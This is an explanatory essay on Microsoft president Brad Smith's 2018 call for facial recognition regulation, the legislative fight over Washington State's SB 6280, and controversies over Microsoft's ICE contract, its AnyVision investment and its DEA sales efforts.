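# Brad Smith's Tools and Weapons and Microsoft's 2018 call for facial recognition regulation

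## What did Brad Smith ask for in July 2018, and what prompted it?

On 13 July 2018, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, asked the United States government to regulate facial recognition, which his own company sold. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm or find out who someone is. In a blog post titled *Facial recognition technology*, Smith urged Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission of experts to advise on what the law should be, and he set out what companies should do in the meantime. Microsoft followed in December with proposals for legislation and six principles for its own conduct. In 2019, Smith and his co-author Carol Ann Browne retold the episode in their book *Tools and Weapons* as a model for governing artificial intelligence more generally.

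Smith acknowledged that a request for regulation "may seem unusual" from a company. He gave two reasons for making it that summer: researchers had reported that commercial facial analysis software worked less well on some groups of people than on others, and in June Microsoft had become involved in a public dispute over a contract with the immigration authorities.

### How facial recognition makes mistakes

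A facial recognition system gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score reaches a set threshold. In verification, it checks one face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. In identification, it searches for one face among many stored faces, as when police run a crime scene photograph through a database. A false match occurs when the system wrongly reports that two images show the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones.

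Identification is the harder task because the software has to reject every wrong face in the database, and each comparison could produce a false match. If a single comparison gives a false match with probability *f* and the database holds *N* faces, a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. When this probability is small, it is roughly *N* times *f*.

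The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems, offers a made-up casino as an illustration in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. The casino keeps photographs of 500 known cheats, and its software makes a false match once in a million comparisons, which sounds superb. Each honest visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm. But 10,000 people come through the door every day, so the staff should expect five false alarms daily. Suppose that one real cheat also walks in and the software catches him: five of the day's six alerts still point at the wrong person. With 50,000 faces on the list instead of 500, the same formula gives nearly 490 false alarms a day. (The formula assumes that the software compares the visitor with each stored face independently. Some search algorithms work differently and hold the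 false alarm rate roughly steady as the database grows.)

Police searches have often run with no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, so if the person in the photograph is not in the database, every candidate is wrong and only a human investigator can clear them, which investigators do not always do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

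### The Gender Shades study

The best-known evidence of bias in early 2018 concerned a related technology, software that labels a face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. (Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft's research arm.) They suspected that the standard test sets hid failures, since about 80 percent of the people in one and 86 percent in another had lighter skin. So they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

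Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate of the three, 6.3 percent. Broken down by group, the result looked very different:

| Group | Microsoft's error rate |
|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% |

IBM and Face++ did even worse on darker-skinned women, with error rates of nearly 35 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap. They looked at South Africa alone, which had good portraits and a wide range of skin types, and found that all of Microsoft's errors there were on photographs of darker-skinned women.

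The products tested in *Gender Shades* guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from recognizing who the person is. The 20.8 percent is therefore not a false match rate, and it would be a mistake to put it into the casino formula. Buolamwini and Gebru were clear about this and left identification and verification to future work, though they cited earlier research that had found recognition systems used by American police to be less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. Smith was less precise when he wrote in July of technologies that were more accurate in "identifying" people with lighter complexions. He didn't name a study, but if he had *Gender Shades* in mind, he treated two different tasks as one. The latest NIST tests, which do measure recognition, show that leading algorithms are very accurate overall but generally still produce more false matches for women,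 for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young, with some exceptions.

### The ICE contract

The row over immigration began with a promotional announcement Microsoft made on 24 January 2018. *Federal agencies continue to advance capabilities with Azure Government* (2018) announced that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that enforces US immigration and customs law, had cleared Microsoft's government cloud service to handle the agency's most sensitive unclassified data. *Microsoft Removes Mention of ICE Cloud Work After Protests* (Bergen and Bass, 2018) identifies the announcement's author as Tom Keane, a Microsoft executive. Keane wrote that the service could let ICE staff "utilize deep learning capabilities to accelerate facial recognition and identification", and that Microsoft was "proud to support" the agency's work. He was describing a possible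 use of the service and did not write that ICE was already using it for facial recognition.

By mid-June the Trump administration was separating immigrant children from their parents at the southern border, and a tweet about the January post spread quickly. According to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Removed And Then Replaced A Reference To Working With ICE*, the passage on ICE was online at 9:50 one morning and gone by 10:00. Microsoft put it back after the outlet's reporter asked about it. A spokesperson said the deletion followed comments on social media and was a mistake, in remarks that Euronews (2018) also carried. The company told BuzzFeed News it would not have worded the post that way in June. Facial recognition was among the services available to ICE, but Microsoft did not believe the agency was buying or using it for anything to do with separating families.

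Microsoft employees who were not reassured sent an open letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, on 19 June. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* includes the full text. They wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, which they valued at $19.4 million, adopt a public policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law, and open its government contracts to review. More than 100 people signed, according to *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018). That evening Jason Zander, the executive in charge of the cloud business, told staff on an internal forum that the work was moving ICE's mail, calendar, messaging and documents to the cloud, with no artificial intelligence or facial recognition. Gizmodo pointed out that this seemed to conflict with the January post and asked the company to explain. Nadella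 spoke out against the family separations but kept the contract.

Smith repeated Zander's account in July, writing that Microsoft had "since confirmed" it. This was the company's own finding about one contract, but Keane's wording does not contradict it. Keane's public blog post was more likely marketing copy listing everything a cloud service can do than the disclosure of a secret project.

The finding did much less to answer the employees. They had quoted the line about facial recognition, but they objected to Microsoft providing the "technical undergirding" for an agency whose conduct they thought inhumane, and email is part of that undergirding. Even a strict law on facial recognition would not have affected a contract for email and calendars. The employees had asked which customers the company should serve, and Smith's post replied with a proposal about how society should govern one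 technology. He had some reason to widen the subject, since workers at Amazon and Salesforce were making similar demands and Google's had done so earlier in the year, but regulating facial recognition was also a more comfortable subject for Microsoft than ICE.

### The post of 13 July

Smith mainly asked Congress to create a bipartisan expert commission, modelled on the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, to advise on new laws and on how Congress could better oversee the executive branch's use of facial recognition. Partly to answer the common worry that members of Congress know too little about technology to legislate on it, he noted that Congress had set up 28 such commissions in the previous decade.

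Smith offered eight issues to consider, each phrased as a question. Three concerned the state. He asked whether human oversight should constrain police use of facial recognition, with limits on treating an unaided match as evidence of guilt or innocence, whether civilians should oversee its use for national security, and what legal measures could prevent racial profiling while still allowing beneficial uses. A fourth question was whether the law should set minimum levels of accuracy. Two more dealt mainly with business. They asked whether shops should have to post a visible notice that they use the technology, and when companies should need consent before collecting someone's image. The last two asked whether people should have a right to know which stored photographs carry their names, and whether those who believe a system has misidentified them should have legal rights.

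Smith's list of questions is good, and only one of them is about accuracy. He argued that the issues would remain even if the software treated all groups alike, because a government that can follow everyone at a political rally is more worrying when its software works well. But the questions did not commit Microsoft to any position, so a reader in July 2018 could not have told whether it would support a consent requirement or lobby against one. The company began to answer them only with its December proposals.

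Smith was more definite about companies, which he said had four responsibilities. They should keep working to reduce bias. They should adopt public principles for facial recognition, which Microsoft promised to do within months. They should deploy the technology more slowly, and Smith disclosed that Microsoft had already turned down some customers' requests where it saw greater risks to human rights. They should also participate fully in the policy debate and share what they know with officials and civil liberties groups.

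He also raised a problem directly relevant to the ICE affair. A company can fairly closely monitor a finished facial recognition service or projects that its own consultants carry out. It has much less control over a customer who rents general computing power and builds a facial recognition system on it. Smith wrote that the distinction would "need consideration" but did not elaborate.

### Should companies regulate governments?

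Smith gave a practical reason and a democratic one for seeking a law rather than simply having Microsoft stop selling facial recognition. The practical reason was that one company's restraint changes little if governments can buy from its competitors. He later built this into his warning about a "race to the bottom". The democratic reason was that elected representatives should weigh public safety against civil liberties. Smith argued that an elected government should set the rules for companies, rather than unelected companies setting them for the government. He added that an agency doing something objectionable today may do something admirable tomorrow, so the rules should outlast any one administration.

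The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied the same day. Its legislative counsel, Neema Singh Guliani, said Microsoft was "absolutely right" that police use of the technology needed full debate, then asked for two things Smith had not offered. She wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on use of the technology until that debate had taken place, and she wanted companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, to stop selling face surveillance technology to governments.

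The moratorium is consistent with Smith's democratic argument, because it would be an act of Congress and he said such decisions belonged to elected representatives. Under Smith's plan, agencies could keep buying and using facial recognition until a commission had reported and Congress had acted on its advice. Guliani wanted them to stop during that period, arguing that nobody had ever explicitly authorized the technology's use.

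That last point also weakens Smith's case against halting sales. His argument is strongest when a legislature has considered and approved a tool, because a company that then refuses to sell it is putting its own judgment above the voters'. A company isn't doing that when it turns away a police department that decided to buy software on its own initiative, without a legislature's approval.

A company that refuses to sell to a government is not regulating it. The company can't forbid or punish conduct, and the government remains free to buy elsewhere, build its own system, or pass whatever law it likes. Smith evidently accepted this in practice, since Microsoft had turned customers away on human rights grounds without waiting for Congress. For the most part, he made a more modest claim, that corporate restraint is an "inadequate substitute" for law. That seems right, but it is no reason to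 keep selling in the meantime. His stronger worry would apply if a handful of companies controlled the whole market and all refused to sell, because their refusal would then start to work like a veto over public policy. But Smith's practical argument depends on there always being another seller.

Forbes' *How Microsoft Is Sparking a Crucial Conversation on Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), a commentary published that day, was warmer towards Smith but raised a related problem. Governments too often misuse such technologies, especially in security and policing, so Smith was asking for regulation from one of the customers that most needed to be regulated. The commentary proposed that companies negotiate specific industry standards with outside groups and submit to independent assessment, without waiting for the law.

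The protest inside Microsoft continued regardless. Later that summer, employees confronted Nadella at a gathering for interns with a petition against the ICE contract. Jezebel's *Microsoft Workers Reportedly Confront CEO With Petition Demanding Termination of ICE Contract* reported more than 300,000 signatures, about 500 of them from Microsoft employees. According to Singh (2026), Microsoft was still supplying ICE with cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools in February 2026, and said it did not think the agency was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

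## What rules did Microsoft want, and what became law?

By December 2018, Smith no longer wanted to wait for more study. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, posted on 6 December, he asked governments to start passing laws in 2019 and outlined what the laws should contain. The Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018) is the transcript of his speech on the proposals that day, including audience questions.

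### The December proposals

Smith proposed seven rules. The first four dealt with bias, the next two with privacy in shops and online, and the last with police surveillance.

1. Vendors must explain what their software can and cannot do, in terms that customers and consumers understand.
2. Vendors must let outsiders test the software for accuracy and bias and publish the results.
3. Organizations that use the software must carry out meaningful human review, in which a trained person checks a result before anyone makes a decision with serious consequences on it.
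4. Those organizations must still obey existing discrimination law.
5. Businesses that identify customers by face must post a conspicuous notice.
6. Customers who walk in past the notice, or carry on using a website that displays one, thereby consent.
7. Police may use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance, meaning to follow a particular person through public places over time, only with a court order or in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury.

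The testing rule would have affected vendors the most. Smith argued that competition could reduce bias, but only if buyers could compare products, and some vendors had stayed out of tests or attacked the testers' methods. Under his rule, a company selling facial recognition over the internet would have to provide an application programming interface (API), which would let a tester's program submit photographs and collect the results. He told the Brookings audience that one important state could achieve this for everyone, because data released in one place is available everywhere. In July he had raised the question of a legal minimum for accuracy, but he now preferred to give testing and market pressure a couple of years first and add stricter requirements if they failed.

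Microsoft stood to do well in such tests. Two weeks earlier, NIST had published an evaluation of 127 algorithms from 45 companies, and by Microsoft's account its own were consistently the most accurate or close to it. Smith cited this to rebut people in Silicon Valley who assumed that a company asking for regulation must be behind, saying, "We are ahead." He also complained that some companies had not submitted their algorithms to NIST. A law that pushed those companies into public comparisons would have helped a vendor near the top of the rankings. We can reasonably infer from Microsoft's position that it had noticed this, but that inference is not evidence of why it made the proposal. Buyers would benefit from independent testing whichever company came first.

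### Faces and phones

For the surveillance rule, Smith drew on *Carpenter v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had decided that June. The Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to obtain phone company records showing which cell towers a customer's phone has connected to. These records reveal where the customer has been. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people have a legitimate expectation of privacy in the record of their physical movements, even though they move about in public and in effect share their location with the phone company.

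Smith argued that a network of cameras with facial recognition can produce the same kind of record, so the same protection should apply. He asked whether our faces deserve as much protection as our phones, and his answer was "a resounding yes". The analogy is good, and if anything the case for faces is stronger, since people can leave their phones at home. But Roberts also wrote that the decision did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras, so a court could decline to extend it to cameras with facial recognition. Smith wanted legislatures to act without waiting for the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

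The analogy also explains a gap in his proposal. *Carpenter* protects a record of someone's movements over time, and many police searches don't create one.

### A suspect and a shopper

Suppose detectives have a photograph of a robbery suspect. Under Microsoft's proposal, they would need a court order to use it for ongoing surveillance, such as following him live through a city's camera network, unless someone was in imminent danger. They would not need one to run the photograph once against a mugshot database and get a name or a list of candidates. Yet a single mistaken match can put the wrong person in jail. Of the December rules, human review would help most, but how well it works depends on the reviewer.

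Smith's rule also left a gap, because it limited when police could follow a specified person but not when they could scan a crowd. His own example shows the problem. To justify the emergency exception, he imagined police realizing that a dangerous person had entered a stadium and needing to follow that person at once. But if facial recognition alerts them, the system must already be checking everyone who comes through the gate.

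Five days later, the ACLU of Washington criticized this omission in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018), warning that governments could adopt general face surveillance without suspecting anyone in particular. It also argued that the emergency exception was too loose, since police had often ignored similar limits after 2001. More fundamentally, it rejected Smith's assumption that the technology would spread regardless of what the public wanted. It ended by repeating the national ACLU's July demands for a moratorium and a halt to government sales.

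Under Microsoft's proposal, a shopper who walks into a supermarket past a sign about facial recognition has consented to it, whether or not she read the sign. The rules protect her from secret use. If the software mistakes her for a known shoplifter, a trained employee should check the result before the shop throws her out. But the rules don't limit how long the shop keeps a record of her visits or who it gives the record to, even though Smith described a mall whose stores pool what they know about each customer. Smith wrote that people could "vote with their feet", but the ACLU of Washington replied that a disabled or poor customer may have only one grocery store within reach.

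Facial recognition can cause trouble even when it makes no mistakes. Washington State's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a slide presentation from the state's privacy office, gives the example of Madison Square Garden in New York, which barred lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. A venue could do the same without breaking any of Smith's seven rules if it posted a sign, identified the lawyers correctly and had a trained guard confirm each match.

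Smith acknowledged that consumer groups would want more on consent and that Europe already required more. But he said the United States could take "one quick step" and learn from experience before deciding on others. When the Brookings moderator asked about limiting the use of face images to the purpose for which an organization first collected them, he said Microsoft had considered it and "offered a more limited step".

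Microsoft's proposed first step on consent was weaker than the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois had passed in 2008. That law required companies to obtain informed consent before collecting biometric data and allowed individuals to sue. Starting small makes sense when nobody knows how a rule will work, but Illinois already had experience with a consent rule that others could learn from.

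### The Washington bills of 2019

The proposals had their first big test in Washington, Microsoft's home state. The Washington House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis 2SSB 5376* (2019) shows that a general privacy bill, SB 5376, included a section on facial recognition that closely followed the December list. Customers would consent by entering a place where a notice was posted, businesses would need human review before making decisions with legal effects, and agencies could conduct ongoing surveillance only with a court order or in an emergency. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and businesses would first have 30 days to correct a violation. The Senate passed the bill 46 to 1, according to Biometric Update's *Proposed Washington State facial recognition and data privacy law stalls in House*.

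A House committee then rewrote the bill. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019) summarizes the committee's version, which would have required businesses to obtain consent before collecting facial recognition data and barred them from using the technology at all for decisions with legal effects. The committee also removed the ban on private lawsuits. Before anyone used a system, independent tests would have to verify that its accuracy did not vary by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. Read literally, this requirement would have amounted to a ban, because any real test will find at least a small difference between groups.

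Ryan Harkins of Microsoft had testified for the bill, but when the rewritten version reached the appropriations committee, his colleague Irene Plenefisch testified against it. The ACLU of Washington opposed both versions as too weak. One opponent at the appropriations hearing said a sign gave people no real way to opt out, because "it is impossible to leave one's face at home". The committee replaced the whole text with a statement of intent about privacy. Legislators then tried to negotiate a new version in private. The ACLU said Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and a business association took part. The full House never voted on the bill.

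Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington said that technology companies had written the original bill. Microsoft may have helped write it, since the bill resembles the company's list and Smith had told the Brookings audience that Microsoft was working with legislators on drafting, but neither fact shows who wrote it.

The ACLU supported a different bill, HB 1654, which proposed a moratorium on government use until the attorney general had reported on whether independent tests showed significant differences in accuracy between groups, a task force had studied the consequences, and the legislature had passed suitable restrictions. Natasha Crampton testified for Microsoft. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) lists her under "Other" rather than "Opposed", but the testimony in that category includes a complaint that the bill would block many good uses,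 such as reuniting missing children with their families. The only other witness listed there spoke for the Department of Licensing, so the complaint was probably Crampton's. IAPP's *Microsoft opposes new Washington state facial-recognition bill*, a trade association's summary of a report in *Wired*, describes the company as an opponent of the bill.

The committee replaced the moratorium with a weaker duty to follow the state's existing rules on biometric data, but the legislature did not pass that either.

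### SB 6280

In January 2020, the legislature took up SB 6280, which covered only government use. Its main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft, as the company acknowledged in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. This was uncomfortable because Microsoft was lobbying for the bill. But Nguyen had been one of three sponsors of the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019), the Senate companion to the moratorium bill Microsoft opposed, so he was not simply following the company's line.

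The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) lists Microsoft in favor of the bill, and the ACLU of Washington and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs against it. The ACLU wanted a moratorium while affected communities decided whether they wanted the technology. Other opponents said the bill would make it harder for police to enforce the law, and objected to its reporting and warrant requirements.

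In March the House passed a much tougher version of the bill by 63 votes to 33. It covered businesses as well as agencies and would have made agencies suspend existing systems until they complied, according to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). It also gave injured people a right to sue, with damages of at least $7,500 for each violation by a business. The Association of Washington Cities (2020) urged its members to lobby against the right to sue, and the Senate refused the House's changes.

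On 12 March 2020, negotiators settled on a final text that no longer included the rules for businesses or the right to sue. Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a bill for a three-year moratorium, called it "a sensible compromise" in Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March but vetoed its task force, which would have included community groups and studied the technology. A separate privacy bill that year, SB 6281, would have regulated businesses' use of facial recognition but failed, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (2020).

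The law took effect on 1 July 2021. The text in the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition* compares with the December list as follows:

| Microsoft's proposal | What SB 6280 requires |
|---|---|
| Plain documentation | Agencies must publish a report on the system's abilities, limits and intended use |
| Independent testing | Agencies must require vendors to give testers access, and vendors must act on unfair differences within 90 days |
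| Human review | Agencies need it for decisions on matters such as criminal justice, housing, jobs and health care |
| Compliance with discrimination law | Agencies may not apply the technology to people because of race, religion, political views or other protected traits |
| Notice in shops | Nothing |
| Consent by entering | Nothing |
| Court order or emergency for ongoing surveillance | Agencies need a warrant or an emergency, with a court order sufficing for missing or dead people; the rule also covers live identification |

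An agency that wants to use facial recognition first files a notice of intent with its "legislative authority", which for a city police department is the city council. It then drafts an accountability report, takes public comments and holds at least three community meetings. It must publish the final report at least 90 days before using the system and update it every two years. The council receives the report but does not have to approve it, although the House's version would have required approval. Systems already under contract in July 2021 are exempt from these requirements until the contract comes up for renewal.

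The report must give the system's rate of false matches and explain how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1 percent. The law does not cap error rates at 1 percent, nor does it define which error rate it means, though the choice makes a large difference. If 1 percent meant one false match in every hundred comparisons, a search of 500 faces for someone not among them would return at least one false match more than 99 percent of the time.

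On police surveillance, Washington's law is stricter than Microsoft had asked for. Detectives need a warrant to use facial recognition to follow a robbery suspect live or to trace his movements through last week's recordings. The law also restricts "real-time or near real-time identification", which covers scanning faces at a stadium gate. The Security Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed the bill, interprets this in its *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020) as prohibiting even a single live recognition without a warrant, a court order or an emergency.

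Police still don't need a warrant to run one old photograph through a database. They can't search with a sketch or use a result as the sole basis for probable cause, and they must tell a defendant before trial that they used the technology. These rules are useful protections against a repeat of the known wrongful arrests, but the sole-basis rule may be easy to satisfy. A detective could show a witness the software's best match and count the witness's agreement as further evidence, even though the face came from the software.

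The ACLU of Washington attacked the final law for leaving agencies free to scan crowds at stadiums and places of worship. This criticism seems overstated for live scanning, given the rule on real-time identification, though police could still search a recording for faces afterwards. Its objection to relying on human review is stronger. People tend to defer to a computer's output, and the law allows an agency to use facial recognition in denying someone housing or food as long as a trained person with the power to change the decision reviews it. The ACLU also pointed out that the law has no enforcement mechanism of its own for agencies that ignore it.

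### The law since 2021

The warrant rule remains in the 2026 edition of the state code, as Counsel Stack's *Use for surveillance, real-time identification, or persistent tracking* shows. It is harder to establish how agencies have applied it, partly because the law sends notices and reports to different places. State agencies file theirs with a technology board, which must post them online, as WaTech's *Facial Recognition* explains. Police departments and sheriffs file with their own city or county, and judges report warrants to the state courts' administrator. The House's version would have made every agency report annually to the state privacy office on its use of the technology, but the final law left that requirement out. The vetoed task force would also have assessed how well the state's laws were working.

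Washington eventually protected the shopper through a health data law, the My Health My Data Act of 2023. The act counts biometric data as health data, including images of a face from which software can extract a template. According to the Washington State slides, it requires specific, informed, opt-in consent and lets individuals sue. Walking past a sign would not seem to meet that standard, so on this point the state has gone well beyond Microsoft's first step.

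The same presentation counted more than 20 bans on facial recognition at city, county or state level by November 2023. Businesses that resisted a right to sue in Washington had reason to worry about the cost. In Illinois, the state supreme court ruled in 2019 that people could sue under the biometric privacy act without showing actual harm, and in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

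By May 2023, Congress had still not passed a law on police use of facial recognition. That month, the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would act against misuse of biometric technology under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power applies to shops and vendors, but not to police departments.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts live facial recognition more tightly than its use on recorded images, much as Washington State's law does. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people, preventing an imminent attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, police normally need advance authorization from a court or independent authority. The act also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately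 scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage, a practice that neither Microsoft's December list nor SB 6280 addressed.

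## Did Microsoft follow its own facial recognition principles?

Microsoft adopted its six principles to govern its own conduct while it waited for legislatures to act. None of the known cases clearly shows the company breaking one, but this is weak evidence that it followed them, because Microsoft promised very little that outsiders could check.

### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft set out the principles in December 2018. Their titles sound alike, but the commitments behind them differ a good deal in strength.

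| Principle | What Microsoft promised to do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Work toward technology that "strives to treat all people fairly" | Error rates for each group, though a bad result would not break a promise to strive |
| Transparency | Document what the technology can and cannot do | The documents, by comparing them with independent tests |
| Accountability | Encourage and help customers to keep human control over consequential uses | Microsoft's published guidance |
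| Non-discrimination | Prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service | Whether the terms contain the ban, but not whether Microsoft enforces it |
| Notice and consent | Encourage private customers to give notice and obtain consent | Microsoft's published guidance |
| Lawful surveillance | Advocate for safeguards on police surveillance, and refuse to deploy the technology where Microsoft believes it would put democratic freedoms at risk | The advocacy, but a refusal only if someone discloses it |

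Only the promise to refuse risky deployments could make Microsoft turn down a lawful sale. The non-discrimination clause bans only what is already illegal, and a shop could ignore Microsoft's encouragement to put up a sign and remain a customer. Yet that same month, Smith was asking legislatures to make signs and human review compulsory for everyone. Microsoft could have required both from its own customers immediately by writing them into its contracts. It presumably didn't because customers who disliked the conditions could go to a less careful vendor, which was the reason Smith gave for wanting a law.

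Even the promise to refuse depends on what Microsoft "believes", and it does not bar sales to governments. Smith told Bloomberg that the principles "would certainly restrict certain scenarios or uses", such as police following a particular person without adequate safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft prepares to operationalize principles for responsible use of facial recognition*. When a Brookings audience member asked whether the principles also applied to the military, Smith did not say yes outright. He replied that they deserved "some very serious attention" and that human review was vital.

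### Two refusals and a prison

Smith had already mentioned turning down deals, some of them with foreign governments. Claims Journal reported that he described two at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. In one, a California law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras to check everyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people, because developers had trained the software mostly on pictures of white men.

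The casino formula shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the database holds 50,000 faces and a single comparison produces a false match once in a million for white men but once in 100,000 for another group. Among innocent people whom officers stopped, about 5 percent of white men would come up as suspects, compared with about 39 percent of the other group.

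Smith's objection was sound, but better software would have resolved it. He gave a different reason for refusing the second deal, which would have put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free". He feared for freedom of assembly, and more accurate software would have increased the danger.

Microsoft agreed to supply facial recognition to an American prison after deciding that the setting was limited and that the technology would make the prison safer. The sale is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's later *Transparency Note*, which tells customers of its face service to avoid settings where people cannot choose whether to enroll. A prison is a clear example of such a setting. The 2018 principle on consent didn't cover prisoners, since it applied only to private sector customers.

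We have only Smith's word for all of this. A Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers the company had turned away, and the prison was not named either. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* says Microsoft repeated the California story in a 2023 report on governing AI, but the company's own report is not independent confirmation.

### AnyVision

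In June 2019, Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, joined a $74 million funding round for AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that the money came from a group of investors. Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy* wrongly attributes the whole sum to Microsoft.

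AnyVision's main product, Better Tomorrow, identifies people in live camera feeds and follows them from one camera to the next. This is very close to the ongoing surveillance that Microsoft wanted police to get a court order for. Microsoft could have seen the risk from AnyVision's sales material. As a precaution, it made AnyVision agree to the six principles and secured the right to audit the company, but it would not explain how it had checked AnyVision's compliance before investing.

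The first allegations came within weeks. According to NoCamels, the Israeli business publication TheMarker reported in July that the Israeli military was using two AnyVision systems: one at 27 crossings and checkpoints, and a much more secret one connected to cameras "deep inside the West Bank". In October, *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* (Solon, 2019) cited five sources who said that AnyVision's technology powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. One source said the project was nicknamed "Google Ayosh", although Google was not involved.

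Solon's sources were anonymous, and the former employees among them had left over broken promises about pay as well as ethics, so some may have had a grudge. But NBC News had also seen a photograph of AnyVision's team accepting Israel's top defense prize in 2018 for a classified project. AnyVision's chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, first denied any knowledge of the project and threatened to sue. The company apologized for the outburst, said it could not speak for any country, and days later denied involvement in anything beyond the checkpoints it had already acknowledged.

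Microsoft hired a team from the law firm Covington & Burling, led by former US attorney general Eric Holder, to investigate. According to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank*, the auditors interviewed AnyVision employees and outsiders, studied company records and technical specifications, watched product demonstrations and visited the company's premises. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), dated 27 March, reported the auditors' finding that the available evidence demonstrated that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance program in the West Bank and never had. The auditors could not substantiate a breach of the facial recognition pledge that Microsoft required of companies it invested in.

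The audit is real evidence against the NBC report, and it would be unfair to call it a whitewash. But Covington acknowledged that "legal restrictions on the disclosure of sensitive information" had limited its review in some respects. The public can't tell how much the auditors were unable to see, and because the alleged project was a classified military one, the restrictions may have covered the evidence that would have settled the matter.

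The auditors confirmed that the technology was in use at the border checkpoints, where a Palestinian worker places an identity card on a sensor and looks into a camera. This is verification, a much narrower use than following people through the streets. But a worker who needs to cross has little choice about it, and Israelis drive through separate checkpoints that don't have this screening. A finding of no mass surveillance doesn't settle whether a company with a fairness principle should want to profit from that arrangement.

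Microsoft decided to sell its stake anyway and to stop making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. It explained that a minority investor generally lacks the control that Microsoft has over its own technology. That is a good reason, but it applied equally in June 2019, when Microsoft thought a pledge and audit rights would be enough.

### The DEA emails

Emails from September 2017 to December 2018 show how Microsoft's sales staff behaved around the time of Smith's July post. The ACLU obtained them by suing for records from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces US drug laws, and released them in June 2020.

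In September 2017, the DEA's apparent chief technology officer wrote about hosting a Microsoft team and wanting a pilot project to test video and audio tools. According to BuzzFeed News, DEA staff visited Microsoft's office in Reston, Virginia, that November to see products including software that could find similar faces and build a face database. A Microsoft employee then asked how they could "take the next step on a prototype". In November 2018, four months after Smith had urged companies to deploy facial recognition more slowly, a Microsoft specialist wrote to the agency again to request a meeting.

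Accounts differ on how far the project went. The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* reports several demonstrations and a training session, and says the DEA piloted the technology. BuzzFeed News could not tell from the same emails whether anyone had built a prototype. The agency had apparently not bought the technology as of November 2018, partly because it worried about the criticism the FBI had received for using facial recognition.

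None of this broke the principles. Microsoft announced them in December 2018 and gave itself until the end of March 2019 to put them into practice, and they would not have ruled out a sale to the DEA anyway. The emails are harder to reconcile with Smith's description at Stanford of a company that thinks through the human rights consequences and turns down sales. The DEA's fear of bad publicity seems to have done more to prevent a sale than any hesitation at Microsoft.

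### The police sales pledge

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith promised that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law governing it, "grounded in human rights". IBM had left the facial recognition business that Monday, and on Wednesday Amazon had paused police sales for a year. Microsoft's pledge had no end date, and a state law would not release the company from it, even the Washington law that Microsoft had supported a few months before.

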